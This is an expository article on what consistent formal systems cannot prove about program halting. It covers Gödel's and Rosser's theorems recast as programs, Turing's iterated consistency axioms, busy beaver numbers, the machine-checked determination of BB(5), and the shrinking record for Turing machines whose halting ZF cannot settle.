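# What consistent formal systems cannot prove about program halting, and what this means for programs that verify programs

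## Programs, proofs and what it means for a formal system to be consistent

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and fixed rules for drawing conclusions from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed, for one comprehensive system and its extensions, that some statements about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved, and that such a system cannot prove that it is consistent, meaning free of contradiction. Five years later Alan Turing defined exactly what a program is and proved that no program can answer certain questions about all programs. The two results are closely related, because every consistent formal system leaves open some statements of the form "this program never halts". Both matter outside mathematics, because engineers prove that software meets its specification, other programs check those proofs, and AI systems now write and judge code. What the theorems imply for that work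 depends on a few definitions, several of which sound alike.

### Programs and formal systems

A *program* is a finite set of instructions that a machine carries out step by step, with as much memory as it needs. The simplest standard model is the Turing machine, in which a head moves along an endless tape of cells, reads and writes one symbol at a time, and follows a finite table that determines its next move. A Turing machine can compute anything that a program in an ordinary programming language can. A program *halts* on a given input if it eventually reaches a point with no further step to take. On every input, a program either halts or runs forever, whether or not anyone can tell which. A true statement that a particular program halts is a *halting fact*, and a true statement that it never halts is a *non-halting fact*.

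In a formal system, a *proof* is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. The last line is a *theorem*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to decide whether a given list is a proof. A program can therefore list every theorem by going through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and printing the last line of each string that is a proof. The listing never ends, so a statement that has not appeared yet may still appear later.

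The weakest system that matters here is Robinson arithmetic, which logicians write Q. It has seven axioms governing zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) adds induction: if 0 has a property, and the property always carries over from a number to the next, then all numbers have it. In symbols,

$$\varphi(0) \wedge \forall x\,[\varphi(x) \rightarrow \varphi(x+1)] \rightarrow \forall x\,\varphi(x),$$

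with one such axiom for every property φ that the language can express. The standard axioms of set theory (*ZF*, or *ZFC* with the axiom of choice) are far stronger and suffice for all ordinary mathematics; adding choice makes no difference to which halting questions they settle. None of these languages mentions programs, but none of them needs to. A finite run is a finite sequence of configurations, each a snapshot of the memory and the current instruction, and a single number can encode the whole sequence. "Program P halts" then becomes "there is a number that encodes a finished run of P".

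A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The ordinary rules of logic allow any statement to be derived from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves both that every program halts and that none does. A system is *complete* if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. Inconsistent systems are trivially complete, but some consistent systems are complete too. Examples are Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of natural numbers but no multiplication, and elementary Euclidean geometry, which Alfred Tarski proved complete. These systems can be both consistent and complete because they are too weak to describe the run of an arbitrary program.

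### Why every halting fact has a proof

Take a small program, *Six*:

```
n = 6
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n by n/2
    otherwise, replace n by 3n + 1
halt
```

Nothing in the rule makes it obvious that the numbers will come down to 1. Running the program settles the matter:

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

That line is a proof in all but notation. Each arrow is an arithmetic step that PA can verify, and the last number meets the condition for stopping. As Hamkins and Nenu (2024) point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, the same method works for any program that halts, because the run is finite and one can write down its entire history and prove that each configuration leads to the next. The checking doesn't require induction, and Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, needs only Q for it. So every formal system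 that contains Q proves every true statement that a program halts. "Provable" means only that a proof exists. If a program halts after more steps than there are atoms in the galaxy, nobody will ever write out its proof by trace.

Now consider *Odd*:

```
n = 1
while n is not 1,000,000:
    replace n by n + 2
halt
```

As *Odd* runs, n increases towards 1,000,000, reaching 999,999 after 499,999 rounds and 1,000,001 after one more. A trace of the run, however long, cannot prove that the program will never stop, because it covers only the steps taken so far. An *invariant*, a property that every step preserves, can prove it. Here the invariant is that n is odd. It holds at the start because 1 is odd, and each round preserves it because an odd number plus 2 is odd. Since 1,000,000 is even, n never equals it and the program never halts. PA can prove this in a few lines by induction, with φ(x)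 as "after x rounds, n is odd", and the proof covers infinitely many steps.

The two cases differ in logical form. *Six* halts because *there is* a step at which it has finished, and exhibiting that step is enough to prove it. *Odd* runs forever because, *for every* step, it has not finished by then. Running a program is enough to produce a trace, but finding an invariant takes an idea, and nobody has a method that always supplies one. If a program returns to an earlier configuration, with the same memory and the same next instruction, it must repeat the same cycle forever, so recording its configurations is enough to detect the loop. Hamkins and Nenu attribute the whole difficulty of the halting problem to programs that run forever without ever repeating a configuration. *Odd* is one of these, because n keeps growing. It has an easy invariant, but there are others that a given consistent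 system cannot prove run forever.

### What consistency guarantees and what it leaves open

If a system containing Q is consistent, that alone guarantees that whenever it proves "P never halts", P never halts. If P did halt, the system would also prove "P halts", using the trace of P's run, and would contradict itself.

Consistency does not guarantee that a theorem of the form "P halts" is true, even though halting is easier to prove than not halting. If a system proves "P halts" for a program that runs forever, the system is inconsistent only if it also proves "P never halts", and it may have no proof of that.

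A third program, *Search*, gives an actual example. It goes through the proofs of PA one by one and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1, so it halts if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, adding the axiom "*Search* halts" gives a system that has a false axiom but is still consistent. A contradiction in the enlarged system would give a proof in PA that *Search* never halts, and hence a proof in PA that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Scott Aaronson uses a system of this kind in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* to show that a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

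The enlarged system proves "*Search* has not halted after 1 step", "*Search* has not halted after 2 steps", and so on for each number, by writing out the trace. It also proves "*Search* halts". This produces no contradiction because a proof is finite, so it can use only finitely many of the separate statements, and the axiom does not specify the step at which *Search* halts. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, observes of a similar case that the separate statements are all provable but the single statement that sums them up is not. The system even proves, wrongly, that it is itself inconsistent, because it contains PA and a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in it. Koskensilta (2006), in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, concludes more generally that Gödel's theorem stops a consistent system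 from proving that it is consistent, but not from proving, incorrectly, that it is inconsistent.

Two stronger properties rule such systems out. A system is *sound about halting* if every program it proves to halt does halt; logicians call this Σ₁-soundness or 1-consistency. A system is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true. Soundness implies soundness about halting, which in turn implies consistency, because an inconsistent system proves every false halting claim. PA with the axiom "*Search* halts" shows that consistency does not imply soundness about halting.

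A system can also be sound about halting without being fully sound. Avigad describes a program D built from the list of all programs that PA proves to halt on every input. On input x, D runs the x-th program on the list on x and adds one to the result. Given that PA is sound, D halts on every input, and its outputs differ somewhere from those of every program on the list. Adding the false axiom "D runs forever on some input" to PA therefore gives an unsound system. Suppose this system also proved that some program R halts when R in fact runs forever. Then PA by itself would prove "either R halts or D halts on every input". Now consider a program that runs R and D side by side and returns the result of whichever finishes first. PA would prove that this program halts on every input, so it would be on PA's list. But since R never finishes, the program has the same outputs as D, and no program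 on the list does. The enlarged system therefore proves a falsehood but never falsely proves that a program halts.

Most work on these questions assumes that PA and ZF are sound, at least in what they prove about numbers. *What Alan T. did for his PhD* (Aaronson, 2011) states this assumption explicitly. It is a judgement about the axioms and cannot be proved from them.

### Why no program decides halting

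No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program halts on that input. Running a program will confirm that it halts if it does, but if it doesn't, the run never ends and gives no answer. Suppose there were a program H that, given the text of any program p and any input, always stops and correctly outputs whether p halts on that input. We could then build a program q that takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p halts when given its own text. If H outputs "yes", q loops forever; if H outputs "no", q halts. Now run q on its own text. If q halts, H must have output "yes", but then q loops forever. If q loops forever, H must have output "no", but then q halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

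The argument is constructive. Any candidate for H can be used to build a particular program q on which that candidate gives a wrong answer or none. A different candidate may handle that q correctly but will fail on another program. The proof is also elementary enough for a machine to check. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) guided a theorem-proving program through the proof for programs written in a simple form of LISP.

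Turing's 1936 paper does not quite contain the result that textbooks usually credit to it. His machines print the digits of real numbers and are supposed to run forever. He proved that no machine can decide whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits, and then that none can decide whether a given machine will ever print a particular symbol. This "printing problem" is nearly the same as the halting problem, since one can rewrite any program so that it prints a special symbol exactly when it is about to stop. Stephen Kleene stated the halting version in 1952, and Martin Davis used the name "halting problem" in print in 1958. Lucas (2021) concludes in *The origins of the halting problem* that crediting Turing with the definition and proof is a mistake, but Hamkins and Nenu find a qualified attribution reasonable because the two problems are so similar.

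### Undecidable, independent, intractable

The halting problem is an *undecidable problem*, meaning a class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. The word "undecidable" applies only to the whole class. For any one program on any one input, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. *Odd* is an instance of the halting problem, and a proof of a few lines settled it. Showing that a particular program is hard or impossible to verify requires an argument about that program.

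An *independent statement* is one that a given formal system neither proves nor refutes. "*Search* never halts" is independent of PA, provided PA is sound about halting, but it is a theorem of ZFC, which proves that PA is consistent. Calling a statement "unprovable" is therefore incomplete without naming the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that any statement is provable in some system, namely one that has it as an axiom. Such a proof gives no more reason to believe the statement than there already was to accept the axiom. Logicians also call independent statements "undecidable", which causes much confusion because the same word describes an infinite set of questions that no single method can answer.

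An *intractable* problem can be solved in principle, but only with too much time or memory to be practical. Halting is decidable but intractable for programs with a fixed memory limit. A program confined to a million bits, counting everything that determines its next step, has at most 2^1,000,000 configurations. If it has not halted after that many steps, it has repeated a configuration and will run forever. Running the program that long would always settle the question, but it is impractical because the number of steps has 301,030 digits. Every physical computer has finite memory, so the undecidability theorem does not strictly apply to any of them. This makes little practical difference, since people who want to know whether a real program halts still look for an invariant, as they would if its memory were unlimited.

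## Why every consistent system misses some true facts about halting

Every formal system that contains Robinson's Q proves that a program halts whenever it does, because the trace of the finished run is a proof. But for every consistent formal system F that contains Q, there is a program that runs forever without F being able to prove it. This is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, stated for programs. A quick indirect proof derives it from the undecidability of the halting problem, and a direct proof constructs the program.

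### The indirect proof

Suppose that F is consistent and proves every non-halting fact. Avigad describes how one could then settle whether a program p halts on an input x. The procedure alternates between running one more step of p on x and checking whether the next string of symbols is a proof in F of "p never halts on x". The answer is "yes" if the run finishes and "no" if a proof turns up.

The procedure always answers, because p either halts or runs forever, and if it runs forever then F, by assumption, proves that it does. A "yes" is correct because p has just halted, and a "no" is correct because a consistent system that contains Q, such as F, never proves that a halting program runs forever. The procedure would therefore decide the halting problem. No program can do this, so the assumption is false, and at least one program runs forever without F having a proof that it does.

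F misses infinitely many true facts about halting. If it missed only finitely many, a programmer could store them in a table, have the procedure check the table first, and so decide halting, which no program can do.

The argument needs consistency only for the "no" answers. The "yes" answers come from running p, so F's proofs that programs halt need not be reliable. A more common version, which Aaronson gives in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, does not run p. It searches F for a proof of "p halts on x" or of "p never halts on x" and accepts whichever comes first, so it works only if F is sound about halting. Trevisan (2015), in *Notes on Unprovable Statements*, finds two faults with that version: it assumes that what F proves is true, and it does not identify a particular statement that F misses. Running p fixes the first fault but not the second.

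We can find a particular statement by tracing where the contradiction comes from. The program q in the proof of undecidability applies the supposed decision procedure to its own text and then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. With Avigad's procedure inside it, q halts only if it finds a proof in F that q never halts. It also simulates its own run, but the simulation never produces an answer because it always lags behind the actual run. Without the simulation, q is just a program that searches for a proof that it runs forever. Salehi and Seraji (2016), in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, present both the indirect proof and the explicit program as forms of a proof by Stephen Kleene, which they think "deserves more recognition".

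### The program D

The explicit program, *D*, needs access to its own text. It cannot simply contain a full copy of itself, since the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. A small trick with quotation avoids this:

```
1  A = "(the text of lines 2 to 5)"
2  me = "A = ", then A in quotation marks, then a new line, then A
3  for each string y, shortest first:
4      if y is a proof in F of "the program with text me never halts":
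5          halt
```

Line 1 quotes only the lines below it, and those lines refer to the quotation by its name, A. Line 2 rebuilds line 1 by writing A in quotation marks, then adds A itself, which supplies lines 2 to 5. The variable *me* now holds the whole text of D (the line numbers are only labels). Programmers call a program that prints its own text in this way a quine, and Maimon (2014) uses one as the first step of his version of the proof in *Versions of Gödel's incompleteness Theorem*. Avigad's proof does not use a quine. His program takes the text of any program as input and searches for a proof that this program never halts when given its own text. He then runs his program on its own text.

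A programmer could actually write D. Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, estimates that a student who did well in a compilers course could write the proof checker in line 4 in a few weeks and a program like D in about a month. Researchers have since found far smaller programs that do the same job for standard set theory.

Lines 1 and 2 take a fixed, finite time. Each check in line 4 also comes to an end, because checking a proof in F is mechanical. D can therefore halt in only one way, by finding a proof in line 4 and going on to line 5:

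$$D \text{ halts} \iff F \text{ proves “} D \text{ never halts”}.$$

Suppose D halts. Then F proves "D never halts", since D has found a proof of it. But D's run was finite, so its trace is a proof in F that D halts. F therefore proves both statements, so it is inconsistent.

Therefore, if F is consistent, D never halts. It tests every string without reaching line 5, so no string is a proof in F of the true statement "D never halts".

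### What soundness about halting adds

"D never halts" is independent of F only if F also cannot prove the opposite, "D halts". If F is sound about halting, it cannot prove "D halts", because that statement is false, but consistency alone does not rule out such a proof.

PA with the added axiom "*Search* halts" shows why. This system is consistent but wrongly proves that it is inconsistent. If it were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including "D never halts" for its own version of D, and D would find that proof and stop. Since the system proves its own inconsistency and can carry out this reasoning, it proves "D halts". In reality, D searches forever. More generally, Salehi and Seraji prove that every consistent system containing Q has a consistent extension that falsely proves that its own version of D halts.

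Gödel met the same gap in 1931 and closed it by assuming what is now called ω-consistency, which means that F never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each particular number, that this number lacks it. This assumption is stronger than the proof needs. According to Salehi and Seraji, the exact condition is that F remains consistent when one adds the axiom "F is consistent". If F includes a modest amount of induction, it can prove the statement "D halts if and only if F is inconsistent". F then proves "D halts" exactly when it proves "F is inconsistent", which happens exactly when adding the axiom would create a contradiction.

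### Rosser's strengthening

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser showed that consistency alone makes a system incomplete. He replaced Gödel's sentence with one that amounts to "for every proof of this sentence there is a shorter disproof". Aaronson wanted an argument about programs instead, and he based one on a task he named the consistent guessing problem.

The guesser takes as input a program M that may stop with the answer "yes", stop with the answer "no", or never stop. The guesser must always stop and guess "yes" or "no". Its guess must match M's answer if M gives one, and can be either if M runs forever.

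No program can perform this task. Suppose a program called *Guess* could. We could then write a program *Contrary* that takes the text of a program p, uses *Guess* to predict what p answers when given its own text, and gives the opposite answer. *Contrary* always stops, because *Guess* does. *Contrary* therefore gives an answer when run on its own text, and *Guess* must have predicted that answer. But *Contrary* gives the opposite of what *Guess* predicts, which is a contradiction.

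If a system F were both consistent and complete, a program could do the task. Given M, the program would search the proofs of F until it found a proof of "M answers yes" or "M does not answer yes", and guess accordingly. The search would end because F is complete. If M answers "yes", F can prove this from the trace of M's run, and a consistent F has no proof of the contrary, so the guess is right. If M answers "no", F can likewise prove from the trace that M does not answer "yes", so the guess is right. If M never stops, F may falsely prove that M answers "yes", but the task allows either guess. No program can do the task, so no consistent F is complete.

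A reader pointed out to Aaronson that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains much the same argument, and *Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) traces Kleene's approach to a 1950 paper. The guessing task is uncomputable but easier than the halting problem. *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* proves that a machine with access to a consistent guesser still cannot, in general, work out which programs halt. The result that no program can guess consistently is therefore stronger than the result that no program can decide halting, and it yields a stronger theorem about formal systems.

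As with Gödel's theorem, one can unwind the argument into an explicit program, *E*. Amit Sahai sketched one in a comment on Aaronson's post, and both Oberhoff and Trevisan use programs of the same kind. E obtains its own text as D does and then carries out this search:

```
for each string y, shortest first:
    if y is a proof in F of "the program with text me never halts":
        halt
    if y is a proof in F of "the program with text me halts":
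        loop forever
```

Suppose F proves at least one of the two statements, and consider the first such proof that E finds. If it proves "E never halts", E halts, and the trace of its run is a proof in F that E halts. If it proves "E halts", E enters an empty loop. The trace up to that point, plus the fact that an empty loop never ends, is a proof in F that E never halts. F is inconsistent in both cases. A consistent F therefore proves neither statement, and E searches forever.

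D ignores proofs of "D halts", so a system can prove that statement without contradicting itself. E responds to a proof of "E halts" by doing something other than halting, which the system can verify, so a system that proved "E halts" would contradict itself. For example, PA with the added axiom "*Search* halts" falsely proves that its own D halts, but it cannot prove that its own E halts or that it doesn't.

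The case of the empty loop uses slightly more than traces. Trevisan separately assumes that F can prove that a program never halts once it has returned to an earlier configuration. PA can prove this by a simple induction. Fenner avoids the assumption with a program that stops in both cases. It answers "no" if it finds a proof that it answers "yes", and "yes" if it finds a proof that it doesn't. Saitou and Noguchi (2026), in *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, have checked both theorems in the proof assistant Lean 4, where Gödel's version assumes soundness about halting and Rosser's assumes only consistency.

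D and E each supply one statement, constructed for the purpose. A proof by Gregory Chaitin supplies infinitely many at once. If all programs are numbered from 0, the complexity of w is the number of the first program that outputs w. "The complexity of w is greater than c" then means that none of the programs numbered 0 to c halts with output w, so it is a claim about programs not halting. One can write a program that searches F for a proof that some w has complexity greater than c, where c is the program's own number, and outputs the first such w. If the program found one, that w would have complexity at most c, and F could prove this from the program's trace, contradicting the proof the program had found. A consistent F therefore proves no statement of this form for that c, although all but finitely many of them are true.

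Salehi and Seraji show that consistency also limits how often F can err in the other direction. F can prove "the complexity of w is at most c" for no more than c + 1 values of w, because only c + 1 programs could output them. For every other w, F can neither prove nor disprove the statement. They also prove that no program can take a description of any such F and pick out a w for which the statement is true and unprovable, whereas with D and E, writing down the statement is routine.

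### What happens without each premise

An inconsistent system proves every statement, including every true statement that a program never halts. But it also proves false ones. D finds a proof of "D never halts" and halts, so the system has proved something false about a program that anyone can run, at least in principle. Avigad's decision procedure also fails, because it may find a proof of "p never halts" before p halts.

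A consistent system can escape the theorem if no program can list its axioms. Suppose we add to Q every true statement of the form "p never halts on x" as an axiom. The result is consistent, since all its axioms are true, and it proves every non-halting fact in one line. But nobody can write line 4 of D for this system, because deciding whether a line of a proof is an axiom would require already knowing which programs halt. *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq*, a computer-checked proof of the theorem, notes that for the same reason the theorem does not apply to the set of all true statements about the natural numbers. Trevisan gives an absurd example of such a system, in which the string "it's trivial" counts as a valid proof of every true statement. A reader learns nothing from a proof in one of these systems without some other way to find out whether it is valid.

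The theorem does not apply to some systems because they are too weak. The language of Presburger arithmetic, for example, cannot express "p halts" for arbitrary programs, so D would have no statement to look for.

Other systems can express non-halting but cannot prove what happens when a program runs. One toy system has no arithmetic, and its axioms are all the statements "p never halts on x", for every p and every x. A program can list these axioms. The system proves every true statement of non-halting, but it also proves that *Six* never halts, although *Six* halts after eight rounds. It is still consistent, because it cannot turn the trace of a run into a proof that the program halts, and so it never contradicts its false axioms. The requirement that F contain Q is there to exclude such systems.

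The proof doesn't need all of Q. Saitou and Noguchi use a weaker theory called R₀, which has hardly any general laws. Besides the rules for equality, it has a separate axiom for each particular sum, such as 2 + 3 = 5, and for each particular product. It also has an axiom for each pair of different numbers, stating that they differ, and one for each number n, stating that the numbers below n are exactly 0, 1, …, n − 1. It has no induction and no axiom that addition is commutative. Its axioms are still enough to verify any finished run, and every consistent extension of R₀ whose proofs a program can check is incomplete.

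### Adding the missing fact as an axiom

Fenner explains that the direct proof establishes only a conditional statement, that *if F is consistent*, then D never halts. This resolves the apparent paradox that a few lines of ordinary reasoning prove something F cannot. F can prove the conditional too if it has a little induction, as PA does. But such an F cannot prove its own consistency, because it could then prove that D never halts. This is how Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows.

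Let F₁ be F plus the axiom "F is consistent", or in terms of programs, "the program that searches F for a contradiction never halts". F proves that if F is consistent, then D never halts, so F₁ proves this too. Together with the new axiom, this gives a short proof in F₁ that D never halts, which F cannot prove.

F₁ can be inconsistent even if F is consistent. For example, if F is the system PA with "*Search* halts", which proves its own inconsistency, the new axiom contradicts what F already proves. But if F is sound about halting, so is F₁. Suppose that F₁ proves "P halts". Then F proves "either P halts or the search for a contradiction in F halts". So F proves that a program that runs the two side by side, and stops when either stops, will halt. Since F is sound about halting, that program halts. The search for a contradiction doesn't halt, so P must.

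But F₁ is also a consistent system whose proofs a program can check. Replacing F with F₁ in line 4 of D gives a new program, D₁, which searches a larger set of proofs. D₁ never halts, and F₁ does not prove that it never halts. Adding the axiom "F₁ is consistent" gives a system F₂ that proves D₁ never halts but does not prove the same of the corresponding program D₂, and so on.

Adding an axiom weaker than the consistency of F can settle whether one program halts and leave another open. Maimon describes two programs, Tweedledee and Tweedledum, that both go through the proofs of F in the same order until they find a proof that one of the two never halts. The program named in that proof then halts, and the other enters an endless loop. If F is consistent, neither program finds such a proof, since the program named would halt and contradict it, so both run forever. Now add the axiom "Tweedledee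 never halts" to F. If the enlarged system proved "Tweedledum never halts", F would prove "if Tweedledee never halts, then Tweedledum never halts". F can already prove that at most one of them halts, so it also proves that if Tweedledee halts, Tweedledum doesn't. Together, these two statements would give F a proof that Tweedledum never halts, which a consistent F doesn't have. The enlarged system therefore leaves Tweedledum open, though adding the consistency of F would have settled both programs.

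A new axiom can also give shorter proofs of facts that F can already prove. The program *Late*, adapted from another of Maimon's, searches every string of up to 10^100 characters for a proof in F of "*Late* halts". If it finds one, it loops forever; otherwise it halts. If such a proof existed, *Late* would loop, F could prove that *Late* never halts, and F would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, there is no such proof and *Late* halts. F can prove this, as it can for any program that halts, but every proof has more than 10^100 characters. F₁ has a much shorter proof, which follows the reasoning in this paragraph. The same argument works for any computable bound, however fast it grows with the length of the program.

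Alan Turing asked in 1939 how far one could get by repeatedly adding consistency statements. Pooling the axioms of F, F₁, F₂ and so on gives a single system, F_ω. A program can list all these axioms, so F_ω has its own D, and the process can continue by adding the axiom that F_ω is consistent. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes Turing's result that, starting from PA, every non-halting fact has a proof at the stage just after F_ω, provided one chooses a suitable way of listing the axioms.

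The trick is in how the axioms are listed. Suppose P runs forever. A program can list the axioms of F_ω while running P alongside, and add the axiom 0 = 1 if P ever halts. Since P never halts, the program lists exactly the axioms of F_ω. The next stage adds the statement "the system that this program lists is consistent". PA can prove that if P halted, the list would include 0 = 1, so the new system proves that P never halts.

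That is a simplified version, but Turing's own proof relies on the same kind of list. As Pakhomov and colleagues explain, we can recognise such a list as a list of the intended axioms only if we already know the statement it is supposed to help prove. In 1962 Solomon Feferman extended the result to every true statement of arithmetic by using a stronger axiom at each stage, called a reflection principle, which states that whatever the previous system proves is true. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that Feferman stressed how little his theorem helps anyone find out what is true. No single list yields every non-halting fact, because the resulting system would be consistent and a program could check its proofs, so it would have a D of its own.

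## How small a program can be whose halting the standard axioms cannot settle

The program D for ZF has to contain a complete proof checker, which might suggest that only long and contrived programs have halting behavior that the standard axioms cannot settle. Asking how long such programs must be requires a measure of size, and the usual one comes from the busy beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

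### What a busy beaver number settles

Radó used Turing machines whose tape cells hold 0 or 1, with every cell starting at 0. A machine with n states can have up to 2n instructions, one for each combination of a state and the symbol under the head. Each instruction specifies a symbol to write, a move left or right, and the next state. The machine halts when it reaches a combination that has no instruction. Because only finitely many machines have n states, there is a maximum number of steps that a halting one can take. This maximum is the *busy beaver number* BB(n). Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

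Anyone who knew BB(n) could find out whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will. No program can therefore compute BB(n) for every n, because that would make the halting problem decidable.

For a particular number k, the statement "BB(n) = k" means that some n-state machine halts after exactly k steps and that no n-state machine halts later. A trace of the machine's run proves the first claim. The second claim says that certain machines never halt, and a consistent system containing PA proves such claims only when they are true. Consistency is therefore enough to prevent such a system from proving a wrong value of BB(n). If the system proves the right value, it can also prove that any n-state machine that runs forever does so, by writing out the machine's first k steps to show that it is still running and then applying the second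 claim.

Let F be any consistent system that contains PA and whose proofs a program can check. Its program D runs forever, but F cannot prove that it does. Some Turing machine with N states starts on a blank tape and simulates D, so F cannot prove the value of BB(N). It also cannot prove the value of BB(n) for any larger n, because adding unused states to the machine doesn't change what it does. F can therefore prove the values of only finitely many busy beaver numbers.

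BB(N) is still a definite number. Aaronson explains in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that independence here means ZFC has no proof of "BB(n) = k" for any explicit k. F can prove every true lower bound on BB(N), because a trace is enough, but it cannot prove the matching upper bound.

According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the smallest n for which ZF cannot prove the value of the nth busy beaver number is at least 6 and at most 215.

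### Five states, all settled

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had determined BB(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this machine was the winner. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports that proof. It came from bbchallenge, an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin started in 2022 and whose contributors mostly have no academic affiliation. A contributor known as mxdys completed the proof in 2024 using Rocq (then called Coq), a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in it.

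Each of a five-state machine's ten instructions has 21 possible values, counting "no instruction", which gives 21^10 or about 16.7 trillion tables. Most of them differ only in instructions that the machine never uses. For example, if the first instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in state A", the machine moves right forever whatever the other nine instructions are, so one argument covers 21^9 tables. The proof therefore starts with an empty table, runs the machine until it reaches a missing instruction, and only then tries each possible value for that instruction. It also treats machines that differ only in the names of their states as one. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever.

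The collaboration wrote programs that it calls deciders. Given a machine, a decider always stops and answers "halts", "never halts" or "unknown", and it is always right when it answers "halts" or "never halts". Every decider must answer "unknown" for some machines, but a collection of deciders can determine whether each machine on a finite list halts.

The simplest decider looks for loops, and it settled 175,373,810 machines, including almost all of those that halt. Some machines return to an earlier configuration. Many more repeat a pattern that shifts along the tape, so no configuration recurs. To detect these, the decider records the state and the symbol read at each step and looks for a stretch of the record that occurs twice in a row. If the head starts both stretches on the rightmost cell it has reached so far, only 0s lie beyond it each time, so the machine reads the same symbols in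 the next stretch and in every one after it.

Another decider settled 6,005,142 machines by keeping only a small window around the head. With three cells on each side, a view might be

$$011\;[B\,0]\;100,$$

meaning that the machine is in state B and reads 0, with 011 to its left and 100 to its right. If the instruction is "write 1, move right, go to state C", the next view is 111 [C 1] 00?, where the question mark stands for a cell that has just entered the window. The decider doesn't know what that cell holds, so it allows every three-symbol block beginning with 00 that it has already recorded on the right-hand side. If those are 000 and 001, it adds both resulting views to its list. It goes back over old views whenever it records a new block, until the list stops growing. The list then includes every view that can occur in the actual run, and probably some that can't. If none of them calls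 for a missing instruction, the machine never halts. The finished list is an invariant, as oddness was for the program *Odd*, except that here a program found it without human help.

Three further methods resolved 6,617 machines, and simulation confirmed that another 183 halt. A simple transformation reduced 24 more to machines already solved. The last 13 needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, settles into a shifting loop that step-by-step simulation could not have found, because the loop begins only after more than 5 × 10^51 steps and each round takes over eight billion steps. The proof for the final machine, Skelet #17, took almost 7,000 lines of Rocq.

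Rocq runs the enumeration and the deciders, and checks the proofs that they are correct. Blanchard and colleagues explain that a sceptic who trusts Rocq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean, another proof assistant. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, translations for the last two machines were finished by 25 July.

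Rocq's logic is stronger than ZF, so a proof in Rocq does not automatically give a proof in ZF. But BusyBeaverWiki notes that this proof uses only techniques that ZF can formalise. ZF therefore settles whether each machine with up to five states halts.

### From 7,910 states to 215

A machine at the other end of the range searches ZF for a contradiction, as *Search* does with PA. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZF cannot prove this without proving its own consistency.

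Aaronson writes that there is almost nothing to understand in the idea, and that the work is in reducing the number of states, since a naive construction would have millions. Only the length of the instruction table matters, not speed or memory, because nobody will ever run the machine long enough to learn anything. Programmers therefore write the search in a small purpose-built language and compile it into a table, so a better compiler shrinks the machine without any new idea about set theory.

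Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked whether the boundary lies near 10, near 1,000,000 or higher still, and they built the first explicit example, with 7,910 states. Their machine did not search for contradictions in ZF directly. Its halting depends on a statement by the logician Harvey Friedman, who said that an even stronger theory leaves it open but never published a proof. Within days Stefan O'Rear had a machine with 1,919 states. BusyBeaverWiki lists the records since then:

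| States | Date | Found by | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | none listed |
| 1,919 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none listed |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | none listed |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | none listed |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 636 | August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour | none listed |
| 588, then 549 | July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
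| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | none listed |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid | none listed |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | "Mira", using ChatGPT | Rocq, by Ketchersid using Claude |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, using ChatGPT | Rocq, using GPT and Claude |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Rocq, using Claude |

Compilers account for part of the fall. Yedidia and Aaronson used one called Laconic, its successor was "Not Quite Laconic", and Wade later built his own. Shorter lists of axioms account for another part. The machine needs to halt exactly when a search for a contradiction in ZF would, so its designer can replace ZF with any shorter list of axioms that is consistent exactly when ZF is. The axiom of choice is unnecessary, and Wade's 432-state machine also leaves out the axiom of regularity, which rules out such things as sets that contain themselves.

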